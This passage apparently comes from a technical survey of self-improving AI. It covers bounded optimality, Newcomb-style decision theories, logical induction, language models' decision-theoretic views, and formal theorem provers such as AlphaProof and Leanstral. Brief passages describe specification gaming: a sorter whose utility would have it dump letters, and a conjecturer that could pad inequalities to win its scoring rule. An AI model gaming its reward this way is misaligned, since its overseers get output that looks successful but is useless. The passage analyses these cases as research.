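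Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that reads addresses on letters and sends each letter to a bin. It has to decide before the next letter arrives. Suppose it can use one of three methods:

| Method | Time needed | Quality of decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| B | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| C | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, C never finishes and scores 0, while B scores 0.5. If it always arrives after 8 seconds, C scores higher. If instead it is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, B finishes in time with probability 0.5 and scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. C finishes with probability 0.3 and scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the less accurate program is better. Running A first as a fallback, and then B, also scores 0.25.

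Doubling the computer's speed reverses the ranking. B now takes 2.5 seconds and scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, while C takes 3.5 seconds and scores 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. Since a speed-up can change which program is best, a system that improves its own compiler should reconsider choices it made when it was slower, so that its gains compound, as self-improvement requires.

Some bounded-optimal program always exists for a machine with a finite memory, since the machine can hold only finitely many programs. Finding it is hard because even a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet name the best one for chess. They prove results for simple machines like the letter sorter, where each program is a short sequence of ready-made methods. They also define a weaker property, which a program has if it matches the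 best one when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor. This makes proofs easier, but a large constant would make the guarantee of as little practical use as the Gödel machine's guarantee about proof search.

The definition also relies on people to supply the environments and the utility function. If the sorter's utility function counted only the letters it handled, the best program would throw every letter into the nearest bin. This is the same problem as with `emptySort`, except that this program would come with a proof that it is optimal.

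### Newcomb's problem

The meaning of "expected utility" becomes unclear when someone can predict the agent's choice. This can realistically happen when the agent is a computer program, because other people can run a copy of it.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives the usual version. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. It knows that a highly accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

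Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. An evidential decision theorist uses the probability of each state given the action, $P(s \mid a)$:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

A causal decision theorist says that the choice can't affect what is already in the box. If the probability that it contains the million is $p$, then $p$ should be the same in both calculations:

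- One box: $p$ × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: $p$ × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of $p$. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) presents these as Nozick's two arguments, which seem equally valid and lead to opposite conclusions. The arithmetic is correct in both. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance, because with these prizes the evidential calculation favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Philosophers have argued about the problem for more than fifty years, and new analyses such as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) keep appearing.

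The best objection to causal decision theory is that, in Newcomb's problem, its followers predictably get $1,000 while other people get $1 million. Its defenders reply that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, and that anyone facing the boxes would still be $1,000 better off taking both. This position is coherent for a person who has to choose once, but more awkward for an agent that can rewrite itself.

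### The successor that a causal agent builds

Suppose a causal agent can rewrite its code on Tuesday. On Wednesday a predictor will read the code and fill the boxes accordingly, and on Friday the agent will choose. The boxes are still empty on Tuesday, so the rewrite can affect what goes into them. A successor that takes one box can expect $990,000, and a successor that takes both can expect $11,000. The causal agent therefore builds a successor that will take one box, even though an agent following causal decision theory would take both on Friday.

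Now add a second predictor, who studied a copy of the original agent on Sunday and filled its boxes that evening. Nothing the agent does on Tuesday can change them. Whatever they contain, a successor that takes both will get $1,000 more. So the agent gives its successor this rule:

```text
if the predictor made its prediction after Tuesday's rewrite:
    take only the opaque box
otherwise:
    take both boxes
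```

On Sunday, a good predictor could have foreseen the rewrite and the rule and correctly left the opaque box empty, so the successor collects $1,000. If the agent had rewritten itself on Saturday, before the prediction, it would very probably have left with a million from both games.

The two games offer the same money for the same choices, and the successor treats them differently only because of when its predecessor edited the code. It's hard to see why that date should matter so much. In the language of tiling agents, the causal rule fails to reproduce itself, because an agent that follows it perfectly will, given the chance, build a successor that follows a different rule. "Choose optimally, according to causal decision theory" is therefore a strange specification for a self-improving system, since the system would use its first improvement to change it.

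### Three alternatives and their problems

An evidential agent takes one box from both predictors, so it has no reason to make this particular change. Its best-known difficulty is the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a genetic condition causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. An evidential agent who would enjoy smoking refuses because smoking would be evidence that it has the condition, even though refusing does nothing to prevent cancer.

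The same mistake could affect software. Suppose that a harmless repair tool would save an agent two hours, but that agents with a hidden fault are more likely to install it. The fault wastes 100 hours, and it is present in 30% of agents that install the tool and 5% of those that don't. The evidential calculation gives an expected loss of 28 hours with the tool and 5 hours without it, so the agent declines a tool that could only have helped. Defenders of evidential theory reply that an agent that has noticed its own inclination to install the tool already has the evidence of a fault, so installing it adds none. This is a fairly good reply for a program that can read its own code, but it works only if the code reveals everything that links faulty agents to the tool.

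Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, aim to get both problems right. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and the agent asks which output would have the best results. An accurate predictor has, in effect, calculated the same function, so the agent's choice determines both the prediction and the action. The functional agent therefore takes one box, whether the prediction came before or after any rewrite. The genetic condition doesn't calculate anything about the agent's decision, so the functional agent smokes.

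Yudkowsky and Soares also claim an advantage over both older theories in Parfit's hitchhiker. In this problem, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to town only if she predicts that they will pay her once they arrive. Once in town, neither a causal nor an evidential agent has a reason to pay, since the rescue is already certain. The driver foresees this and leaves them behind, but she rescues a functional agent because she predicts that it will pay.

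The best objection to functional theory is that it requires the agent to work out what "would have" happened if a mathematical truth were false. Suppose the agent's function in fact returns "one box". This is a mathematical truth, like 7 + 5 = 12. To compare its options, the agent must work out what would happen if the function returned "both boxes", which is mathematically impossible. In ordinary logic, an impossible assumption implies everything, so the agent could prove both that taking both boxes would bring a trillion dollars and that it would bring nothing. People ignore the silly conclusions and keep the sensible ones, but there is no generally accepted set of rules for doing this. It is also unclear which other processes count as calculating the same function. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent's code clearly does, while one that guesses from the name of the agent's manufacturer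 probably doesn't, and there are many cases in between.

In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent uses its original probabilities to choose a complete policy and then sticks to it. In the counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays the $100 on heads, even though it knows that it will get nothing in return.

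An agent that expects many such offers will do well by paying, though many people find paying absurd. The stronger objection is that the agent's choices depend on its original probabilities. If those were badly wrong, the agent keeps choosing the policy that looked best under them, much as AIXI with a dogmatic prior keeps pressing the left button. A designer who adopts updateless theory therefore has to get the prior right at the start, and Leike and Hutter found no principled way to do that.

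No one's preference for a particular answer, including mine, belongs in a specification unless the users share it.

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

All of these theories also assume that the agent knows the logical consequences of what it believes. A real agent that is considering new code may have the complete source and still not know what the code will output. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty. Let $\varphi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If $\varphi$ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the rules of probability require anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of $\varphi$.

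*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoning under this uncertainty. It describes a market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. Each day a slow, reliable process publishes more theorems. Traders are programs that place orders based on the prices, and each must run in polynomial time, a standard definition of reasonably fast. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it.

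To see why this forces sensible prices, suppose the market charges 30 cents for "the $n$th digit of π is a 7", for every large $n$. A trader can sell one share, wait for the digit to be published, and then sell the next. It receives 30 cents per share and pays out $1 when the digit is a 7, which happens about one time in ten. Its average profit is therefore about 20 cents per share, or $200 over a thousand digits. As long as it keeps its bets small enough to survive an unlucky run of 7s, its profit has no limit. A market that meets the criterion must therefore move its price towards 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better.

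Many other guarantees follow from the same criterion. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. They come to reflect patterns that a fast program can describe, often long before anyone could prove the individual cases. Prices don't get stuck at 0 or 1 for statements that nobody can prove or refute. The market also learns accurate beliefs about its own current prices, and learns to trust its future prices more than its present ones. This trust in its future prices is a form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem makes difficult for an agent that relies on proof.

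Self-reference causes less trouble here because traders can't react abruptly to a price. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 40 cents the statement is true, so traders should buy, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so at some price in between the traders neither buy nor sell.

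Their algorithm for running such a market lists all the fast traders and combines them into one firm, with smaller and smaller stakes for traders further down the list. Every trader has a budget, and the firm can never be more than $2 down. Each day the algorithm searches through possible sets of prices until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most a small amount, whatever turns out to be true. This limit is 50 cents on the first day and halves each day after that, so the firm's total gain stays below $1. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm would also make unlimited profits, so no trader can.

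The search makes the algorithm far too slow to use. If the firm trades in just 40 statements, there are about a trillion combinations of true and false to check for each set of prices, and about 10⁸⁰ possible sets even if prices are in whole cents. The guarantees also cover only what happens eventually, so a market could give terrible prices for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate how long to wait before the price of every provable statement stays close to $1. If one could, it would give a general method for deciding which statements are provable, and no such method exists. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and point out that it doesn't choose actions or decide what to think about next.

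An agent could use a better approximation, and language models already give rough probabilities for unproved statements. But the guarantees apply only to methods that satisfy the criterion, so an approximation would have to be judged by its record on statements that are later proved or disproved.

### Language models on Newcomb-like questions

DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests separately whether a model understands decision theory and which version it favours. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and another 130 ask for the model's own attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Random guessing would get 40% of the first group right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's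 Claude Fable 5 got 98%, so the benchmark can hardly measure further progress.

The models' attitudes are also quite consistent. An informal test of early-2026 models found, in the words of its title, that *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*. (A "thirder" answers one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a separate puzzle about probability.) A thesis at the University of Latvia, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 answers from 15 models on 64 problems and found 84% support for evidential theory. That figure may overstate the models' support for evidential theory, since functional theory gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* asked models directly to choose a theory, and Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional theory 100 times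 out of 100.

This agreement is weak evidence that functional theory is correct. The models learned from much of the same text, and an experiment with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows that training can shift models' views without giving them any new argument. The experiment put Kimi in a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Causal reasoning favours defection, because neither copy can affect the other's choice. Evidential reasoning favours cooperation, because the copies will probably do the same thing.

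The training compared each answer with others from the same model and reinforced those that scored above average. In a group of four answers where three cooperate, each cooperator meets two cooperators and one defector, and averages (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3 of a point. The defector averages 2. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely and cooperation less likely. This continues until every copy defects and scores 0, although each would score 1 if they all cooperated. A self-improvement loop that used the same comparison to decide which changes to keep would also leave the model worse off.

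The effect spread beyond the game. In 1,000 open-ended answers, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. Its new opinions were not very stable, though. The model said yes 18 times out of 20 when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in this game, up from none before training. But it never said yes when asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users mostly favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game. The experiment used an artificial game designed to produce the effect with few resources, so we can't infer from it how much ordinary training changes a model's decision theory.

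### Two theorems that a proof assistant accepts

Researchers have formalised several central results about rational choice. In 2018 Julian Parsert and Cezary Kaliszyk proved the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Isabelle. According to the theorem, an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Under one of these axioms, independence, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Maximilian Schäffeler and Mohammad Abdulaziz have used Isabelle to verify standard algorithms for finding optimal policies when an agent knows the probabilities and rewards of its environment.

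These proofs remove doubt about the reasoning, and the verified algorithms could be useful parts of a real planner. But the proofs don't show that anyone should accept the axioms. Many people violate the independence axiom when one option is a certain gain, and some still do so after hearing the argument for the axiom. A proof in Isabelle can show that their preferences violate the axiom, but not that they are making a mistake.

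Newcomb's problem makes the limit especially clear, because both sides' calculations are easy to write in Lean:

```lean
theorem one_box_is_better :
    (0.99 : ℝ) * 1000000 > 0.99 * 1000 + 0.01 * 1001000 := by
  norm_num

theorem both_boxes_are_better (p : ℝ) :
    1000000 * p + 1000 > 1000000 * p := by
  linarith
```

The tactics `norm_num` and `linarith` do the arithmetic, and the kernel accepts both theorems. The names conflict, but the kernel doesn't check names, and the theorems don't contradict each other because they are about different quantities.

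A Gödel machine would run into the same difficulty. Suppose a predictor has already filled the boxes, and the machine is considering a rewrite that would make it take only one. It could prove from evidential axioms that the rewrite raises its expected reward by $979,000, or from causal axioms that the rewrite lowers it by $1,000. Both proofs would be valid, so whether the machine changed its code would depend on which axioms its programmers had given it.

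## AlphaProof: learning from proofs that a computer accepts

A Gödel machine needs axioms about the outside world before it can prove that a rewrite is worth making. A program that only proves theorems has an easier job, because Lean can check each attempt without such axioms. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trains a neural network on the proofs that Lean accepts. Lean doesn't check the changes to the network's weights, so the developers test the network on held-out problems to find out whether it has improved.

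### OpenAI's prover of 2022

OpenAI had already trained a Lean prover in this way. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that reads the current goal and suggests tactics, which a search program then tries. The model also estimates how long the rest of the proof will be, so the search can start with goals that look nearly finished.

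They improved it by expert iteration, which means training a model on the solutions its own search has found, then searching again with the improved model:

```text
model 1 = a language model trained mainly on people's Lean proofs
for k = 1 to 8:
    use model k to search for proofs of a large set of statements
    keep the proofs that Lean accepts
    model k+1 = the base model, retrained on people's proofs
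                and all the proofs found so far
```

About 25,000 of the statements came from Mathlib. A generator produced another 5,600, all inequalities, and the researchers translated 327 exercises by hand, most of them from textbooks for school competitions.

OpenAI announced a score of 41.2% on miniF2F, the benchmark that researchers later used to examine LEGO-Prover, against an earlier best of 29.3%. These figures are for the validation half of the benchmark, with eight attempts at each problem. On the test half, the score rose from 29.2% to 34.5%. The eight rounds also account for only part of the gain. Model 1 already scored 35.5% on the validation half and 31.1% on the test half, so the rounds added 5.7 points on one and 3.4 on the other. (Model 1 had trained on one early batch of its own proofs, so this slightly understates the value of the method.)

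In a better test of the loop, Polu and colleagues compared the retrained models with a second copy of model 1 that kept searching with its weights fixed. The retrained models proved more theorems, even after an adjustment for the extra computing that retraining uses. The process is recursive in the sense defined earlier, because each model finds proofs that help train the next.

The gains shrank, though. On Mathlib theorems kept out of training, the share proved at the first attempt rose from 56.3% for model 1 to 62.6% for model 9, or about 2 points each time the model number doubled. If that trend continued, the next 2 points would take another nine rounds.

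### Why difficulty has to rise gradually

A prover that learns from its own proofs learns little from a statement it can't prove. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one proof in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $k$ is 1,000, this is about 0.1%. Across 1,000 statements of this difficulty, the prover would make a million attempts and find, on average, one proof to train on. If $p$ is one in a hundred, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce a proof.

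Easier problems help because proofs consist of steps. Suppose a theorem needs ten steps, and the model picks the right step a quarter of the time. Then $p$ is $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. Practice on shorter proofs with similar steps might double the chance at each step to a half, which would raise $p$ to $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. At that rate, 1,000 attempts find a proof about 62% of the time.

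When a program learns a game such as chess by playing against itself, the difficulty rises gradually because its opponent is always about as good as it is. A theorem's difficulty doesn't adjust to the prover's ability, so a weak prover has to be given easier theorems.

Polu and colleagues tested this with their inequality generator, which can nest well-known inequalities inside each other to a chosen depth. They gave the model some sample proofs at depth 1 but none deeper. The retrained models worked up through the shallower inequalities and proved 6 of the 800 at depth 6, while the copy that never retrained proved none. This is a low success rate, but later rounds can train on those six proofs.

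Finding suitable problems by hand is harder. The prover eventually proved 100 of the 327 translated exercises, which Polu and colleagues take as a sign that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

### Eighty million statements

AlphaProof's developers dealt with this mainly by producing far more statements through autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of Google's Gemini model turned about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements by translating each problem in many different ways.

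AlphaProof also helped to train the translator. For some problems the developers already had a correct translation, and a small version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the translator's version was equivalent to it. The translations it proved equivalent became training examples, and the improved translator then produced better problems for AlphaProof.

The finished translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems at the first attempt, but only a third of those in combinatorics. AlphaProof can still learn from a mistranslated problem. If the translator leaves out a condition, such as $x$ being positive, the statement may become false, but AlphaProof can train by disproving it. For each attempt, it chooses at random whether to look for a proof or a disproof, and it trains on both.

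A wrong translation matters much more if people want to know whether the original theorem is true. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report that their prover found a short disproof of a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture that was missing a hypothesis. Mathematicians have known the conjecture to be true for two decades. The wording of the formal statement is one of the first things to check in any claimed Lean proof of a famous open problem, such as the Riemann Hypothesis.

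A program called the matchmaker chooses which of the 80 million statements AlphaProof attempts. It favours new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It gives low priority to statements that AlphaProof always or never solves, for which $p$ in the formula above is close to 1 or 0. It also allows more search time after each failure, up to a limit.

### How AlphaProof searches and learns

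The network has 3 billion weights. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a goal with the tactic a person used next. Given a goal, it suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain.

The search builds a tree of goals. At each goal $s$, it picks the tactic $a$ with the highest value of

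$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

This formula leaves out a setting that adjusts the probabilities. Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has already picked $a$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability the network gives it. $Q(s,a)$ is $\gamma^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the estimated number of steps left, including $a$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The first term favours tactics that seem close to finishing the proof. The second favours tactics that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely picked, and $c(s)$ sets the weight of this term.

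For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $c(s)$ is 1, and the search has picked tactic A eight times and tactic B once. A seems to be five steps from a proof and B seven. The network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.3. Then A scores 0.66 + 0.20 = 0.86 and B scores 0.53 + 0.45 = 0.98, so the search tries B next. If the estimates don't change, it then goes back to A.

A good search can find proofs that complete attempts would almost never reach. In the ten-step example, if the network could always recognise a correct step, it would need about four tries at each step, or 40 in total, instead of about a million complete attempts. The network's real estimates are much less reliable, but even imperfect ones can save a great deal of work.

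Some tactics split a goal into several parts, all of which need a proof. AlphaProof then prioritises the part that looks hardest, since proving the easy ones is wasted effort if the hard one is impossible. Each tactic carries a penalty of 1, but only the penalties on the longest branch count. If the parts need three and five steps, the penalty for them is five, which encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

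When AlphaProof finds a proof or disproof, its network trains on the tactics in it. AlphaProof discards failed attempts. About 90% of the training examples come from AlphaProof's own results and 10% from Mathlib.

The software around the kernel has to be reliable too. AlphaProof looks for disproofs using a private axiom that amounts to "if a statement is false, then it is true". The axiom lets it switch from a goal to its negation, but would also allow proofs of false statements if finished proofs could use it. AlphaProof therefore rechecks each result in ordinary Lean and confirms that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt much of AlphaProof's method on a small scale in *NanoProof*, and found that a widely used interface to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs. A network trained on such proofs would learn to produce more of them.

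AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU days. The success rate on held-out problems rose throughout training. The final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps each, which earlier versions couldn't match even with far more search. AlphaProof trains on the proofs it finds, so a later version can collect more training data from the same amount of computing.

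### Practising on variants of one problem

When a problem is still too hard, AlphaProof trains on variants of it. For an inequality in three variables, for instance, a useful variant might set two of the variables equal or propose a lemma for the proof. Gemini writes the variants with the help of 791 examples, and promising variants serve as the starting point for more. Up to 15 rounds of this produce hundreds of thousands of variants. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem together until it solves the original.

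Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and 189 Putnam problems:

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The results in the last row took 1,000 times as much computing as those in the second and were about 15 and 17 points higher. Results also depend heavily on the subject. With variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the olympiad problems in number theory but 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

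The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad was a cleaner test because the developers froze AlphaProof before the problems came out. AlphaProof proved three of the six problems, two in algebra and one in number theory, for 21 points. One of these was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem for another 7 points. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The total of 28 out of 42 was in the silver-medal range, one point below gold. AlphaProof's score alone would have earned a bronze.

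AlphaProof trained for two to three days on variants of each problem, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six. Experts translated the problems into Lean for it, although in a side experiment the automatic translator also produced correct versions of the three that AlphaProof solved. Those three also required finding an answer before proving it, so Gemini proposed 500 candidates for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

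### Provers that invent their own conjectures

AlphaProof's variants still start from a problem that a person supplied, but a prover can also invent problems as part of its training. Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (2025) uses a language model as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer reads a known theorem and proposes a related statement, the prover tries to prove it, and Lean checks the attempts. The prover trains on its successful proofs, and the conjecturer trains on the statements that the prover barely managed to prove.

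Suppose the prover makes 16 attempts at each conjecture. If 15 succeed, the conjecture was too easy. If none do, it may be too hard or false. If two succeed, the difficulty is about right, and the conjecturer learns to propose more like it. As the prover improves, these conjectures become too easy, so the conjecturer has to find harder ones. This restores some of the benefit a chess program gets from playing against itself.

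But a conjecture can be hard without being useful. The conjecturer could take a simple inequality and add irrelevant terms until the prover can barely prove it, and Lean would accept the proof. The flaw is in the scoring rule, as with Eurisko's H59, not in the checker. Dong and Ma therefore filter the conjectures and favour ones that resemble a supplied collection of unproved statements, so people still influence what the system practises.

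They reported that their system proved about twice as many of the statements in a large collection as earlier expert iteration had. It did less well on harder problems. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025* lists it as solving 8 problems with 3,200 attempts per problem, while ByteDance's SeedProver solved 331. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inventing conjectures, since the systems also used different models and amounts of computing.

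Gabriel Poesia and colleagues went further in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). Their system started with only the axioms of a small field, such as arithmetic or group theory, and no human proofs. Over successive rounds, it proposed conjectures that would have been harder for its earlier versions to prove.

AM tried to invent new concepts as well as statements about them. None of these systems quite does this. AlphaProof works within the definitions that people have put in Mathlib. In 2024 those definitions couldn't express many olympiad geometry problems, so DeepMind needed AlphaGeometry. Hubert and colleagues regard theory building, the continuous addition of new concepts, as a major remaining step before AI can do research mathematics in this way.

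### Leanstral 1.5 and the newest scores

According to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), the company's free prover solves 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. Mistral trained it by reinforcement learning in two settings. In one, it submits a proof or disproof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. In the other, it edits files and completes unfinished proofs in a larger project.

Its score depends heavily on how many tokens it may use per attempt. With the same weights and eight attempts per problem, it solves 44 problems when each attempt is limited to 50,000 tokens, 244 at 200,000, 493 at 1 million and 587 at 4 million. Mistral puts the cost at about $4 per problem, and estimates that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, which solves seven fewer problems, costs at least $300 per problem.

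Mistral also tested Leanstral on software. A tool translated code in 57 repositories from the programming language Rust into Lean. Leanstral then guessed what the code was supposed to do and wrote properties that the code should satisfy. It tried four times to prove each property and, if every attempt failed, tried four times to prove the property false.

This process flagged 47 violated properties, of which 11 pointed to real bugs, including 5 that nobody had reported on GitHub. One was in a function that added 1 to its input. If the input was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, which ordinary tests could easily miss, the program either crashed or silently gave a wrong result.

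The other 36 flagged properties didn't lead to real bugs. Mistral doesn't explain why, but it's probably because Leanstral misunderstood what the programmer wanted. A proof that code violates a property is only useful if the property was a real requirement, so someone still has to review all 47. That is a reasonable amount of work to find 11 bugs, but the flags would be a poor signal for an AI that repaired its own code without review.

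Newer systems have little left to solve in PutnamBench. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several that report solving all 672 problems. One is Aleph Prover, at about $74 per problem according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*. Some of the benchmark's statements were wrong, and when Aleph's score was 668, Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph had given counterexamples to 15 statements. Scores still differ on harder benchmarks. On FATE-X, 100 algebra problems at the level of doctoral exams or above, Leanstral solves 34. Moalla and colleagues' h1, which gives a general-purpose model access to Lean, solves 90 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. h1 also settled eight problems that a public collection of conjectures listed as open.

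### Does formal training improve other reasoning?

Training on one kind of formal problem can help with another. When Polu and colleagues ran expert iteration on Mathlib alone, the score on the validation half of miniF2F rose from 35.5% to 38.3%, even though miniF2F's competition problems look quite unlike Mathlib's theorems. Adding the exercises and inequalities raised it to 41.2%, but lowered the success rate on Mathlib itself from 62.6% to 61.7%. Leanstral's results on software are weaker evidence of transfer because its training included working in code repositories, although Mistral says it trained the model mainly for mathematics.

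It's less clear whether formal training improves reasoning in ordinary language. AlphaProof's network produces only tactics, so its results don't test this. Some of what a prover learns is also specific to its tools. Here is how OpenAI's 2022 prover handled an inequality about the sides of a triangle, adapted from the 1964 Olympiad:

```lean
nlinarith [sq_nonneg (b - a),
           sq_nonneg (c - b),
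           sq_nonneg (a - c)]
```

This is the entire proof. The model supplied the facts that the squares of $b-a$, $c-b$ and $a-c$ are never negative, and the tactic `nlinarith` combined them with the assumptions. Choosing the right squares takes some mathematical skill, which could be useful elsewhere. But a person writing the proof on paper would also have to do the algebra and explain it, and the model got no practice at either.

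A good experiment would train two copies of the same general-purpose model with the same amount of computing, one on proofs that Lean accepts and the other on written solutions to similar problems. Researchers would then compare them on written problems, including some outside mathematics. Without the second copy, they couldn't tell whether any improvement came from formal proof or from extra practice at mathematics.

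General-purpose models have become good at formal proof. *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, January 2026) describes a system built entirely on such models that solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. This looks like transfer from informal to formal reasoning, but the models may have practised extensively in Lean, and the companies behind them don't publish enough about their training to confirm either explanation.

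### The loop, the base model and computing

The best evidence that the training loop works comes from experiments that change little else. OpenAI's retrained models proved inequalities that the fixed model never proved, and AlphaProof's network improved throughout its main training, as measured by tests with the same amount of search. Kripner and Straka's small version of the method solved 50.8% of miniF2F's test problems with 16 attempts each, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing. So the method doesn't require a huge amount of computing, though AlphaProof scores above 96% on a corrected version of the same benchmark.

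However, the loop probably isn't the main reason for the most recent gains. Moalla and colleagues use an existing model without training it further. Their program lets the model edit a proof, shows it Lean's errors and summarises its progress when the record gets too long. They tested the program on 100 formalised research conjectures with known solutions. AlphaProof had solved 50 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general-purpose model, matched that for an estimated 30 cents or less per problem, and reached 64 with a budget of about $5.

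Stronger models do better with the same program. On FATE-X, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 81 problems at about $113 each, while GPT-5.6 Sol solves 90 at about $38 each. GPT-5.6 Sol also proved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad, for about $8 each. It was released before the competition, so its training data couldn't have included the solutions. The workflow also makes a large difference. On 100 Putnam problems with a limit of $20 each, Gemini 3 Flash solves 69 in h1 and 18 in an older system. A later section covers provers that rewrite their own workflow.

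These results don't show that learning from checked proofs has stopped being useful. The general-purpose models may owe part of their skill to similar training, and Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect most of them. Specialised provers also remain competitive on some tasks. Axiom Prover was first on Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems, with 264 solved, and Liu describes it as relying on massive training for this field. But participants submit their own solutions, so the leaderboard doesn't compare systems at equal cost.

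The 2022 experiment would be worth repeating with two copies of a current model, one trained through several rounds of expert iteration and the other given the same amount of computing for longer searches. Retraining clearly won in 2022, when the model could rarely chain together more than two or three difficult steps. Today's models can abandon a failed approach and try another within a single attempt, so longer searches are a much stronger alternative to retraining. The experiment would need harder problems, because a model that already solves nearly all of PutnamBench has little left to learn from it.

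## The 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was still unsolved when a prover attempted it, unlike most of the problems in the last section. The Riemann zeta function is the sum $1+1/2^s+1/3^s+\dots$ for complex numbers $s$ with real part above 1, and mathematicians extend it in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. The hypothesis is that wherever this function equals zero, $s$ is either a negative even number or has a real part of 1/2.

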